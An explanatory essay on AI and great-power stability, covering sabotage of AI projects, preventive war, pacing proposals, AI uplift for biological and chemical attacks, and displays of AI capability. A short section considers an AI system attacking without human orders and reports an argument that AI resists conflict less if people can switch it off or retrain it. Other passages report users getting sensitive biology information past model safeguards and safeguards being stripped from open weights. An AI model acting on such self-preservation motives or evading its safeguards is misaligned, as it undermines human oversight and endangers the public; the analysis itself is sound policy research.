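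Better security makes both spying and sabotage harder. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic recently found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Companies have good reasons to do this, including keeping their models away from criminals, but each repair also removes a possible way in for a foreign government that wants to watch or disrupt the project. If covert methods stop working, that government is left with physical attacks. MAIM depends on AI companies keeping out thieves while staying open to a great power's intelligence services, which is difficult for any security team to do.

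Even successful sabotage may not delay dangerous AI capabilities by much. Anthropic has postponed its next model's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a delay of this kind, with other research continuing, sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. A hacker who ruined one training run and set the company back six weeks might delay those capabilities by about as little.

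Destroying the computers would do more damage, because researchers need them for experiments as well as training. But copies of the model could survive elsewhere, and the victim would know that someone had attacked it. The steps least likely to start a war may achieve the least, which pushes a frightened government towards riskier ones. Even physical attacks may not be enough. Iran's nuclear programme has survived them so far, even though it is a much slower and more visible target than software.

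A supporter of MAIM can answer that the effects of sabotage do not have to be permanent. A state can repeat it, and a developer that expects repeated setbacks may decide to negotiate. This is plausible if progress takes years, but much less so if the final stage of development takes weeks.

### Retaliation

An attack on a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, so such buildings are already targets in war. But those attacks are weak evidence of how the United States would respond to a peacetime missile strike on a data centre in Virginia.

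A state considering sabotage can roughly weigh the expected benefit against the risk of nuclear war. In the earlier example, B's breakthrough cuts A's later share from 600 to 100, so sabotage with a 50 per cent chance of preventing it is worth 250 to A. If A would lose 5,000 in a nuclear war, it should accept no more than a 5 per cent risk that sabotage leads to one. If the sabotage has only a 10 per cent chance of working, it is worth 50, and the acceptable risk falls to 1 per cent. Nobody can measure such risks this precisely, and a government that thinks it is about to lose everything may not try to estimate them.

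Hendrycks and colleagues hope to keep the risk low by starting with quiet measures and making the later steps known in advance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to control AI. It proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

Much of this dispute depends on whether AI could make nuclear retaliation impossible. MAIM is most credible to people who think it could, because the loser of the AI race would then be helpless. If AI could not, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect, the loser keeps its deterrent and much of its bargaining power. In the example, its later share might fall to 40 per cent instead of 10, which would make peace worth up to 500. That is still less than the 610 from war, but the 610 assumes a war that does little damage, which is unrealistic against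 a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### How likely a preventive war is

Researchers who accept the logic of preventive war still disagree about how often that logic would lead to war. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the range and Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is a working paper whose analysis RAND also published. It considers three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Burdette and Demelash judge preventive war unlikely, but find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

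This second finding is a problem for MAIM, which focuses on the fears of the country that is behind. The commitment problem may explain the finding. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and what it would lose if a rival caught up, so it may be much more certain about the coming shift in power. It may also expect its new capabilities to let it attack with fewer losses. A country that is behind has to risk a war over a system that may never work as promised.

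RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they cannot tell how large or how close the danger is.

Leaders' beliefs about AI therefore matter as much as what the technology can do. Import AI (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, concludes from the RAND analysis that telling policymakers AI will transform the world may itself make war more likely, although most people would think it crazy not to tell them. An estimate that was low in 2025, when fewer officials took AGI seriously, may also rise.

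### Promising not to use the advantage

A country in the lead could instead try to convince its rivals that it would not use its advantage to destroy them. Patell and Guest call this strategy "restraint" and the act it rules out "trampling". The United States could still develop powerful AI, but it would have to make a believable promise about what it would do afterwards.

Two problems could make it hard for a country to trust a rival's promises about AI. The power-shift problem is that AI could make today's incentives trivial. A promise backed by $100 billion is less credible if AI later makes the country that made it many times richer. The type-shift problem is that intentions change, both because new leaders take office and because overwhelming power may change the leaders who have it. Beijing could believe an American president's promise and still worry that the next president, or the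 same one two years later, would break it.

These problems weaken most of the costly signals described earlier. Sunk costs are especially weak signals, because an aggressive state also wants to avoid an attack while it is still vulnerable. It would gain more than a restrained state from reaching the advantage safely, so it would give up at least as much to look peaceful. Tying hands works only if someone will punish a broken promise, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

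Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, which a state incurs up front and recovers by behaving well. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Washington might try to take them back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at once. It is harder to know how many chips would be enough and whether any American government would agree to send them.

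The United States could take some smaller steps now, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI models should behave, or giving Congress more control over the use of force. These measures could easily leave loopholes. One past bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover a first strike with AI-derived weapons, which could involve no troops and end within hours.

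A promise not to trample rivals would be strongest if breaking it were impossible, for example because the AI could not or would not help. Developers cannot yet make models refuse requests reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can often remove its refusals cheaply. The guarantee would also have to bind every later model that the first one helped to build. Rivals would also need proof that no secret system existed, which Patell and Guest think might require tracking much of the computing power in the United States.

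Hendrycks and Khoja argue that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that this leaves out the possibility of deliberately building trust. They concede that restraint would probably not reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to abuse it, but real rivals are unlikely to be so sure.

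In the earlier example, if B's breakthrough is certain, B has to convince A that A will get at least 51 per cent of the later good, or A fights. If the chance of a breakthrough is 50 per cent, a believable promise of 42 per cent is enough, and if the chance is 20 per cent, a promise of 15 per cent is enough. Restraint is therefore most useful early, while the breakthrough is still in doubt. But early promises have the most time to weaken, and a conspicuous one might convince rivals that Washington expects to succeed.

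### Cooperating instead of racing

Many people who want their country to race see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the argument with simple payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*. If neither country races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does, although both countries would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

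They think this picture leaves out most of the dangers of racing. Racing makes it harder to keep AI under human control, gives others a motive for preventive war, and may not bring domination even to the winner. Suppose these dangers reduce the payoff of a lone racer from 4 to 2, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. A country now does better to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back (3 rather than 2), but still does better to race if it expects its rival to race (1 rather than 0). Each government's main problem is then to convince the other that it will hold back.

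Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a related result with more elaborate game models. Adding shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control could create the conditions for cooperation, but only if leaders factor those dangers into their decisions. A government that thinks the dangers are exaggerated is still playing the game without them, and its rival has to guess which game it is playing.

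Cooperation also requires a way to verify that the other side has stopped. Inspectors under a Cold War treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz, who treat MAIM as a form of arms control, find no comparable test for AI.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The aim is to avoid disaster however the technology develops. A country that can survive losing the race has less reason to start a war to avoid losing. Its rivals may still object, because they could no longer use sabotage to hold back an AI industry that can withstand an attack.

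### Slowing down by agreement

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing AI development in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and those countries would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei's second essay, published at the end of November, outlines legislation for the United States. Its most concrete proposal is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build later ones. The government could also block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk.

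Pacing and MAIM both target the moment when AI takes over its own development, but pacing relies on regulators and evaluators instead of saboteurs. If pacing worked, it would also make sudden breakthroughs less likely, along with the resulting jumps in power that give rivals a reason to attack.

Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period, and The Straits Times attributes the gap between this and his own recommendation to pressure from competition and investors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already objected in September that the industry should not regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The proposed law would partly address the objection to self-regulation by letting a government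 agency lengthen the wait.

Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The estimate for a 14-day wait is a delay of about four weeks. These figures are medians from wide ranges.

If Pimpale is right that the American lead over China is about seven months, the longer wait would use up at least half of it unless China slowed down too. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and has other ways to hold China back, including controls on exports of advanced chips.

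A shorter American lead should ease Beijing's fear of a sudden defeat, but if Burdette and Demelash are right, it could also tempt a leading country that already had AGI to strike before it lost its monopoly. China also wouldn't learn much from evaluators who report to American companies and agencies. If the United States slows its own laboratories while restricting China's supply of chips, Beijing may think it still intends to win. Amodei does want to coordinate with China on safety, and he welcomes a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

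Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that Washington is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have the United States continue as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Depending on how it did this, the two countries could still end up threatening each other's data centres.

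## The case for defence over retaliation against AI-assisted biological and chemical attack

Threats of nuclear retaliation and sabotage are aimed at governments, which have cities and data centres to lose. AI could also help small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and these groups have neither. Many specialists doubt that threats would deter such groups and prefer defences that would make their attacks fail. *A Deterrence by Denial Strategy for Addressing Biological Weapons* (Parthemore and Weber, 2021) recommended this approach to the United States after the country's poor response to COVID-19 had raised fears of a deliberate attack. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, had hosted a workshop in 2019 on how to make biological weapons obsolete.

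### Why threats of punishment fit poorly

An attacker that weighs the consequences compares what it might gain with what it might suffer. Let s be the chance that the attack works, G the attacker's gain if it does, q the chance that the victim finds out who did it, and C the harm the victim would then inflict. The attack looks worthwhile when

s × G > q × C.

Suppose an attack has a 50 per cent chance of success and would gain the attacker 100 units, while retaliation would do it 500 units of harm. The expected gain is 50, so the threat of retaliation deters the attacker only if it thinks its chance of being identified is above 10 per cent. Satellites would detect a long-range missile leaving its launcher, so that chance is close to 100 per cent for a state that launches a nuclear missile strike. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that AI could lead to weapons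 whose origins are very hard to trace, such as biological weapons that take a long time to cause symptoms. If the chance of identification fell to 5 per cent, the victim would have to threaten more than 1,000 units of harm to deter the same attacker.

For a group that has no territory and whose members expect to die, C may be close to zero, and then even identifying the group with certainty does little to deter it. But the group still has to choose a weapon, and if a bombing is worth 20 to it, it will prefer the biological attack only while s is above 20 per cent. Defences that let only one biological attack in ten succeed would therefore deter it from that attack, though it would probably turn to bombing instead. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), which drew on a survey of weapons experts, points out that conventional weapons are typically much easier to acquire, use and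 control.

### Arsenals that have to stay secret

Biological weapons are a poor deterrent because rivals won't fear an arsenal they don't know about, and a government has strong reasons to keep one secret. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, so a member that displayed them would prove that it had broken the treaty. It might also show its rivals which vaccines to prepare. Koblentz (2003), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, argues that secrecy weakens deterrence and also makes it harder for civilian leaders to oversee their own programmes. The Soviet Union ran a huge programme after joining the Convention, but Western governments learned its scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, so it could hardly have deterred them before then.

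Hinting at an arsenal is dangerous too. Saddam Hussein kept others guessing about weapons Iraq no longer had, partly to deter Iran, which helped the United States make its case for invading in 2003. Koblentz told the book website Rorotoko that biological weapons cannot deter in the same way as nuclear weapons, although people call them "the poor man's atomic bomb".

The major powers also found these weapons hard to use. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* recounts that President Nixon, who renounced them in 1969, thought they had little value on the battlefield and were unreliable as deterrents. According to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), American planners had left them out of war plans because they could not be stored for long and might harm friendly troops. AI could make them more attractive to states by making their effects more predictable. This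 would be useful in an attack, but a government would still have to hide the weapons, which would limit their value as a deterrent.

Unlike biological and chemical weapons, large swarms of armed drones are not banned by any treaty, and a state can show them off in a parade. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn has argued that a swarm that picks its own targets is a weapon of mass destruction, because it could kill on a large scale and could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. But drones do not multiply as a disease does, so mass killing would take thousands of them. Investigators can try to trace the wreckage, but border radar may not see where a swarm came from, because it can be launched inside the target country. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers with drones launched from trucks inside Russia. Jamming works badly against drones that navigate by themselves, so a defender needs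 interceptors that cost about as little as the drones.

### Whether anyone could deter an AI system

An AI system might one day attempt an attack without a human order. Threatening retaliation would deter it only if it understood the threat, had something to lose and expected to avoid that loss by holding back. Developers cannot yet reliably tell what a model would treat as a loss, and deleting one copy might matter little to it if others survived.

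Few writers have taken up the question. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a paper on cyberattacks, suggests that an AI attacker's decisions may be easier to understand than a human's. Defenders who had captured the system, or owned a similar one, could inspect it to learn how it would respond to their defences or provocations. If the attacker could update the system, those findings might soon be useless. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that an AI system has little reason to avoid conflict if people may switch it off or retrain it at will. They propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, which would give them something to lose.

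Denial does not require knowing an AI system's goals. The system still has to get a person or a machine to make the weapon, and a supplier can check a DNA order without knowing who or what placed it. This protection will weaken as laboratories automate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an experiment in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by an AI model.

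### How much AI helps beginners

Researchers measure AI's help, which they call uplift, by comparing people who can use AI with people who have only the internet. The gains look large when the task is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests the experts had taken. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so their scores may understate their ability. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, which means that many participants used them badly.

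*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, which found much less benefit from AI. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together model the production of a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. One group could use leading AI models with their safety filters off, and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

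The trial had too few successes to measure the effect on completion precisely. Its confidence interval runs from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to AI raising it 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though that estimate is also compatible with no effect. The AI group did get further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. On one task the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

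Anthropic's tests of its 2025 models showed a similar gap between planning and laboratory results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2.53-fold gain with Claude Opus 4 in a planning trial, and no evidence of uplift in a laboratory test with eight people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos and states that people untrained in biology often lack skill rather than knowledge.

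Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model crosses the card's first threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2. It cannot say with confidence whether the model crosses CB-1, so it treats the model as if it does. Rival governments may also read the CB-1 finding as a display of capability.

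The evidence behind that judgment is mixed. On a test of practical virology knowledge, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 against an expert average of 0.22. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with it gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. In a harmless exercise, five teams, each combining biologists with AI specialists, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. But the model guessed at some figures and got others wrong by a factor of ten. People who knew enough to challenge it tended to catch such errors, while others repeated them.

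The next version, released in November, did somewhat better. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its system card, which reports that 13 of the 16 people in one biology exercise said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model, but that graders have so far given no plan more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not said what score would have met that threshold.

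Other developers publish weaker evidence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices drew up plans with either Beam or a competing model, Kimi K3, and concludes that neither offers material help. The result was not statistically significant, and comparing two AI models does not measure how the novices would have done without AI.

### Why some experts still see large barriers

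Bajema and Zarka doubt that AI changes most attackers' plans. The data needed to train a specialised model are often secret or do not exist, and a user without expertise may be unable to tell good advice from a mistake stated confidently. An attacker who makes a weapon still has to deliver it. The experts they interviewed also thought analysts overestimate attackers' originality, since most attackers prefer methods they already know.

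The record so far supports them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed at least 13 people, far fewer than it might have. The same history can also be read as a warning, because the cult needed better technical advice, which AI might supply. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that researchers overstate how much of a barrier the need for hands-on skill is. In the laboratory trial, five novices completed the core tasks without AI, although a real attacker would first have to find a laboratory as well stocked.

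How much AI adds also depends on who uses it. Chan and colleagues expect lone attackers to gain mainly information, while an organised group can pool skills and equipment to act on it. An insider at a legitimate laboratory can bypass many controls. A state is already highly capable and may gain proportionally less, but even a small improvement could matter more in its hands.

A modest improvement in skill can still lead to many more successful attacks if more people attempt them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) separates the number of attempts from the chance that each succeeds. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and also doubled the number of attempts, successful attacks would become 2.8 times as frequent. Laboratory trials don't measure how many people would attempt an attack, because their participants had no wish to hurt anyone.

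### Making an attack fail

Unlike a nuclear attacker, which has to destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons to disarm it, a biological attacker has to get past every obstacle. If an AI model's safeguards, a supplier's checks and the difficulty of delivery each independently stopped half of all attempts, only one in eight would get through.

Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with the sequences of known dangerous organisms. AI makes this screening harder by designing sequences that work like a dangerous one but look different. In a test of designing sequences that evade screening but still function, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores show whether the designs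 would work. Laboratories can also buy desktop machines that make DNA, so screening has to cover those too. For chemical weapons, the nearest equivalent is controlling the sale of ingredients.

AI companies can refuse to help with such attacks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* adds that the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to watch for misuse. Blocking requests also obstructs legitimate science. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August the company cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85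 per cent because it was stopping too much harmless work. It still barred fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same research can serve medicine or weapons.

Nobody can put safeguards back on a model that anyone can download and alter. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of AI tools for biology which found that 61.5 per cent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Closed models also give out sensitive information. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting it despite the safeguards.

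If an attack gets through, a government can still reduce the attacker's gain by limiting the damage. Suppose infections double every five days. A monitoring programme, such as sewage testing, that finds the outbreak 20 days sooner catches it four doublings earlier, when one-sixteenth as many people are infected. Developing a vaccine takes longer. The United States first authorised a COVID-19 vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and the G7 countries have since backed a goal of 100 days. Even 100 days would allow 20 doublings at the same rate, enough for one case to become about a million.

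Protective equipment can fill part of that gap, because a good mask works against a germ that nobody has identified. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, masks and other measures only need to prevent more than two-thirds of those infections for the outbreak to shrink. Chemical attacks leave less time, since victims may need protection or an antidote within minutes, but the poison does not spread from city to city.

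A scholar quoted by George Mason University (2024) distrusts retaliation but argues that supporters of denial underestimate how hard biological weapons are to make. She would instead strengthen the existing barriers to making them, a policy she calls "biodissuasion", and expects this to achieve more at a much lower cost.

### The case for keeping the threat of retaliation

States have far more to lose than terrorists, and export controls may not stop them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2024) thinks controls on materials and knowledge are unlikely to keep biological weapons from a government with money and a modern research sector, so others have to change what it wants. *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026) likewise calls denial important but insufficient alone.

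Iraq's restraint in the 1991 Gulf War is the usual example of successful deterrence by threat of punishment, but the threat may explain only part of it. Iraq had biological weapons and did not use them, which *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* attributes to fear of retaliation as well as doubts about whether the weapons would work. President George H. W. Bush had warned Saddam Hussein in a letter against using chemical or biological weapons and against destroying Kuwait's oil fields. Iraqi troops still set fire to hundreds of wells, so the threat did not deter Saddam from everything it covered.

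Several nuclear powers say they might answer a biological or chemical attack with nuclear weapons. Britain promises not to use them against non-nuclear states that comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 2021 it reserved the right to reconsider if chemical and biological weapons, or new technologies of comparable impact, made that necessary. The American nuclear review of 2022 said that nuclear weapons also deter a narrow range of other attacks with strategic effects. Russia's 2024 doctrine permits a nuclear response to the use of other weapons of mass destruction, and India keeps the same option for a major biological or chemical attack. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first.

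In *The US must separate nuclear deterrence from biological weapons*, Parthemore and Weber (2021) call for Washington to declare that its nuclear weapons exist solely to deter nuclear attack, which they think would make the nuclear threat more credible. The European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* also expresses doubt that nuclear threats have worked, since governments still regularly accuse one another of having biological weapons programmes. It argues that deliberate biological attacks are harder to attribute than nuclear ones.

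Attribution can improve, however. In an essay reprinted by NTI, Yassif, Korol and Kane recommend more transparency, better attribution and clearer accountability to change a state's calculations. In the example above, the threat works once q passes 10 per cent, far below the standard of proof in a criminal court. A state programme also employs many people who might talk, so investigators do not have to rely on the germ alone. AI could help them sift the evidence, but also help an attacker plant false clues.

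Formal proof of who carried out a chemical attack can take years. In April 2018, during Syria's civil war, the United States, Britain and France acted on their own intelligence and bombed Syrian government sites a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. International inspectors did not formally blame the Syrian air force until January 2023. But the United States had already bombed a Syrian air base in 2017 after an earlier chemical attack, and that punishment had not prevented the one in Douma.

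### When an outbreak looks like an attack

Retaliation, unlike defence, also risks punishing someone for a natural outbreak or an accident. In April 1979 at least 66 people died of a rare disease in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but for years some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military compound.

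The victims were Soviet citizens, so nobody had reason to retaliate. If the wind had carried the leak across a border during a crisis, the neighbouring government might have thought it was under attack, and even a truthful denial from Moscow would have been hard to believe. COVID-19 raised similar suspicions without such a crisis. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and in 2023 American intelligence agencies still disagreed about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory.

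Better forensic methods would reduce these mistakes, but when attacks are rare, most accusations could still be false, as with missile warnings. If 2 of every 100 suspicious outbreaks were attacks, investigators who recognised both but wrongly found an attacker in 5 per cent of the others would make about seven accusations, five of them false.

Leaders usually have weeks to investigate an outbreak, compared with minutes to assess a missile warning, but they may feel they have less time if the disease strikes their armed forces. In March 2020 COVID-19 put the American aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* out of action for weeks. A similar outbreak among missile submarine crews during a confrontation could look like the start of a disarming strike. The Nautilus Institute's *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era* therefore considers both natural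 and deliberate outbreaks as possible causes of nuclear escalation.

A government wrongly accused of an attack could invite foreign doctors to examine patients and take samples. In 1979 the Soviet government could not do that without exposing a programme it had promised not to have. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors of its own who could visit a country and resolve such an accusation.

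## How governments read displays of AI capability

A secret biological arsenal or AI system cannot deter rivals who don't know it exists. A government that wants others to fear or respect its technology has to show some of it, but whatever it shows may help a rival prepare. In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long (2020) examined this trade-off for capabilities that depend on secrecy. They found that states in long peacetime rivalries have more reason to reveal such capabilities than most earlier scholars had concluded. A state is more likely to reveal a secret capability if it could duplicate what it gives away, and if it doubts that the rival can counter it.

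### When showing a weapon pays

Suppose a state sees a 20 per cent chance of war with a rival, and has a secret weapon that would cut its losses in that war from 100 to 40. If it keeps the secret, its expected loss is 0.2 × 40 = 8. If it reveals the weapon, the rival becomes more cautious, the chance of war falls to 10 per cent and the expected loss falls to 4. But the rival may then build a counter. The weapon would no longer deter or protect, and the expected loss would rise to 0.2 × 100 = 20. If c is the chance of a counter, the expected loss from revealing is

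4(1 − c) + 20c,

which is below 8 only while c is under 25 per cent. A state with a second weapon in reserve can afford to be bolder. If the reserve would hold its losses to 60 after the rival had countered the first weapon, revealing pays until c reaches 50 per cent.

A state sometimes reveals a capability because it wants a rival to react. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, points out that a rival that only partly understands what it has seen may spend money on needless defences. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* adds that states may reveal secret capabilities during a crisis as a substitute for military action, to make brinkmanship less risky, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. Against these benefits, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, a published exchange about Green and Long's article, discuss the risk that technology will spread.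 That risk is serious for AI, because a rival that learns a method works can set its own researchers to reproduce it.

A display of AI capability could also provoke the attack it was meant to deter. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States could pursue superintelligence without a significant risk of great-power war only under one of three conditions, such as being able to mislead its rivals about its progress. Even then they see a dilemma, because rivals can keep pace by stealing the project's results if foreign spies can get in, and may turn to military force if they cannot. A government with a large lead in AI therefore has a reason to hide it that a government with a new missile usually lacks.

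### Why AI is harder to display than a missile

Outsiders can measure much less about a country's AI than about its missiles. Foreign radars can track a test missile and measure how far it flew. The missile obeys the same physics in war, and the country can fire only as many as it has built.

Analysts cannot count copies of an AI model from satellite images as they count missile silos. A developer can copy a trained model onto any suitable computer, so the number of working copies depends on how many chips are free to run it, which the images do not show.

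An AI system that succeeds in a demonstration may still fail in war, where the enemy will have its own decoys. Governments watching the demonstration cannot know whether they saw a typical run or the best of fifty. The same is partly true of missile tests, but a government that doubts one can at least wait for the next and compare.

A copied or altered model looks the same as the original to outside observers. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so a foreign official who watches Fable refuse a request learns little about what another copy would do. A government could show a rival a cautious system and run a retrained version later the same day.

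Hacking ability is a special case because the best proof of it is a software flaw that the system has found, and the software's owner can repair the flaw once it is revealed. Before AI, experts might have needed months to find such a flaw, which was a good reason to keep it secret. If an AI system can find another the next week, each flaw is replaceable, and by Green and Long's reasoning the system's owner should be more willing to reveal some.

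Rivals also have to decide whether to believe what they are told. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies Quek's four kinds of costly signal to AI. It mainly examines how governments and companies can make their intentions believable. One of its examples is Anthropic's decision to hold back its first chatbot until a competitor had released a similar product. By giving up the commercial advantage of going first, the company made its caution more credible.

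The same test works for claims about what a model can do. Suppose officials in Beijing think there is a 30 per cent chance that a new American model is a serious hacking threat. If the company would boast about the model 90 per cent of the time when the threat is real and 60 per cent of the time when it is not, a boast should raise their estimate only to 39 per cent. If the company would refuse to sell the model to the public 80 per cent of the time when the threat is real and 10 per cent of the time when it is not, a refusal alone should raise their estimate from 30 to 77 per cent. A refusal is weaker evidence if officials suspect the company is using the refusal as advertising.

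### China's missile test and America's drone plans

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese nuclear-powered submarine fired a long-range missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific. Chinese experts quoted in the state-run *Global Times* said the test proved that the navy could retaliate from anywhere in the western Pacific (Guo and Liang, *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine*, 2026). The defence ministry was far more modest. Its spokesman called the launch a routine part of annual training, said Beijing had notified the relevant countries, and denied that China was in an arms race with anyone (Xinhua, *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency*, 2026).

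Foreign experts mostly believed the *Global Times* version. In ABC News' *China's ballistic missile launch was a message for the US* (2026), Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment said the main message was that China's armed forces were acquiring "a very strong strategic nuclear capability". Another analyst, Collin Koh, thought they were getting close to an operational capability. The launch was good evidence that the missile works and that an order can reach a submarine at sea, but much weaker evidence that the submarine could stay hidden in a war. The Jerusalem Post's *China submarine missile test reveals progress and persistent nuclear challenges*, an analysis by Reuters, reports that the United States and its allies already try to track these submarines with aircraft and seabed sensors, and that observers expect these efforts to grow as China's capabilities do.

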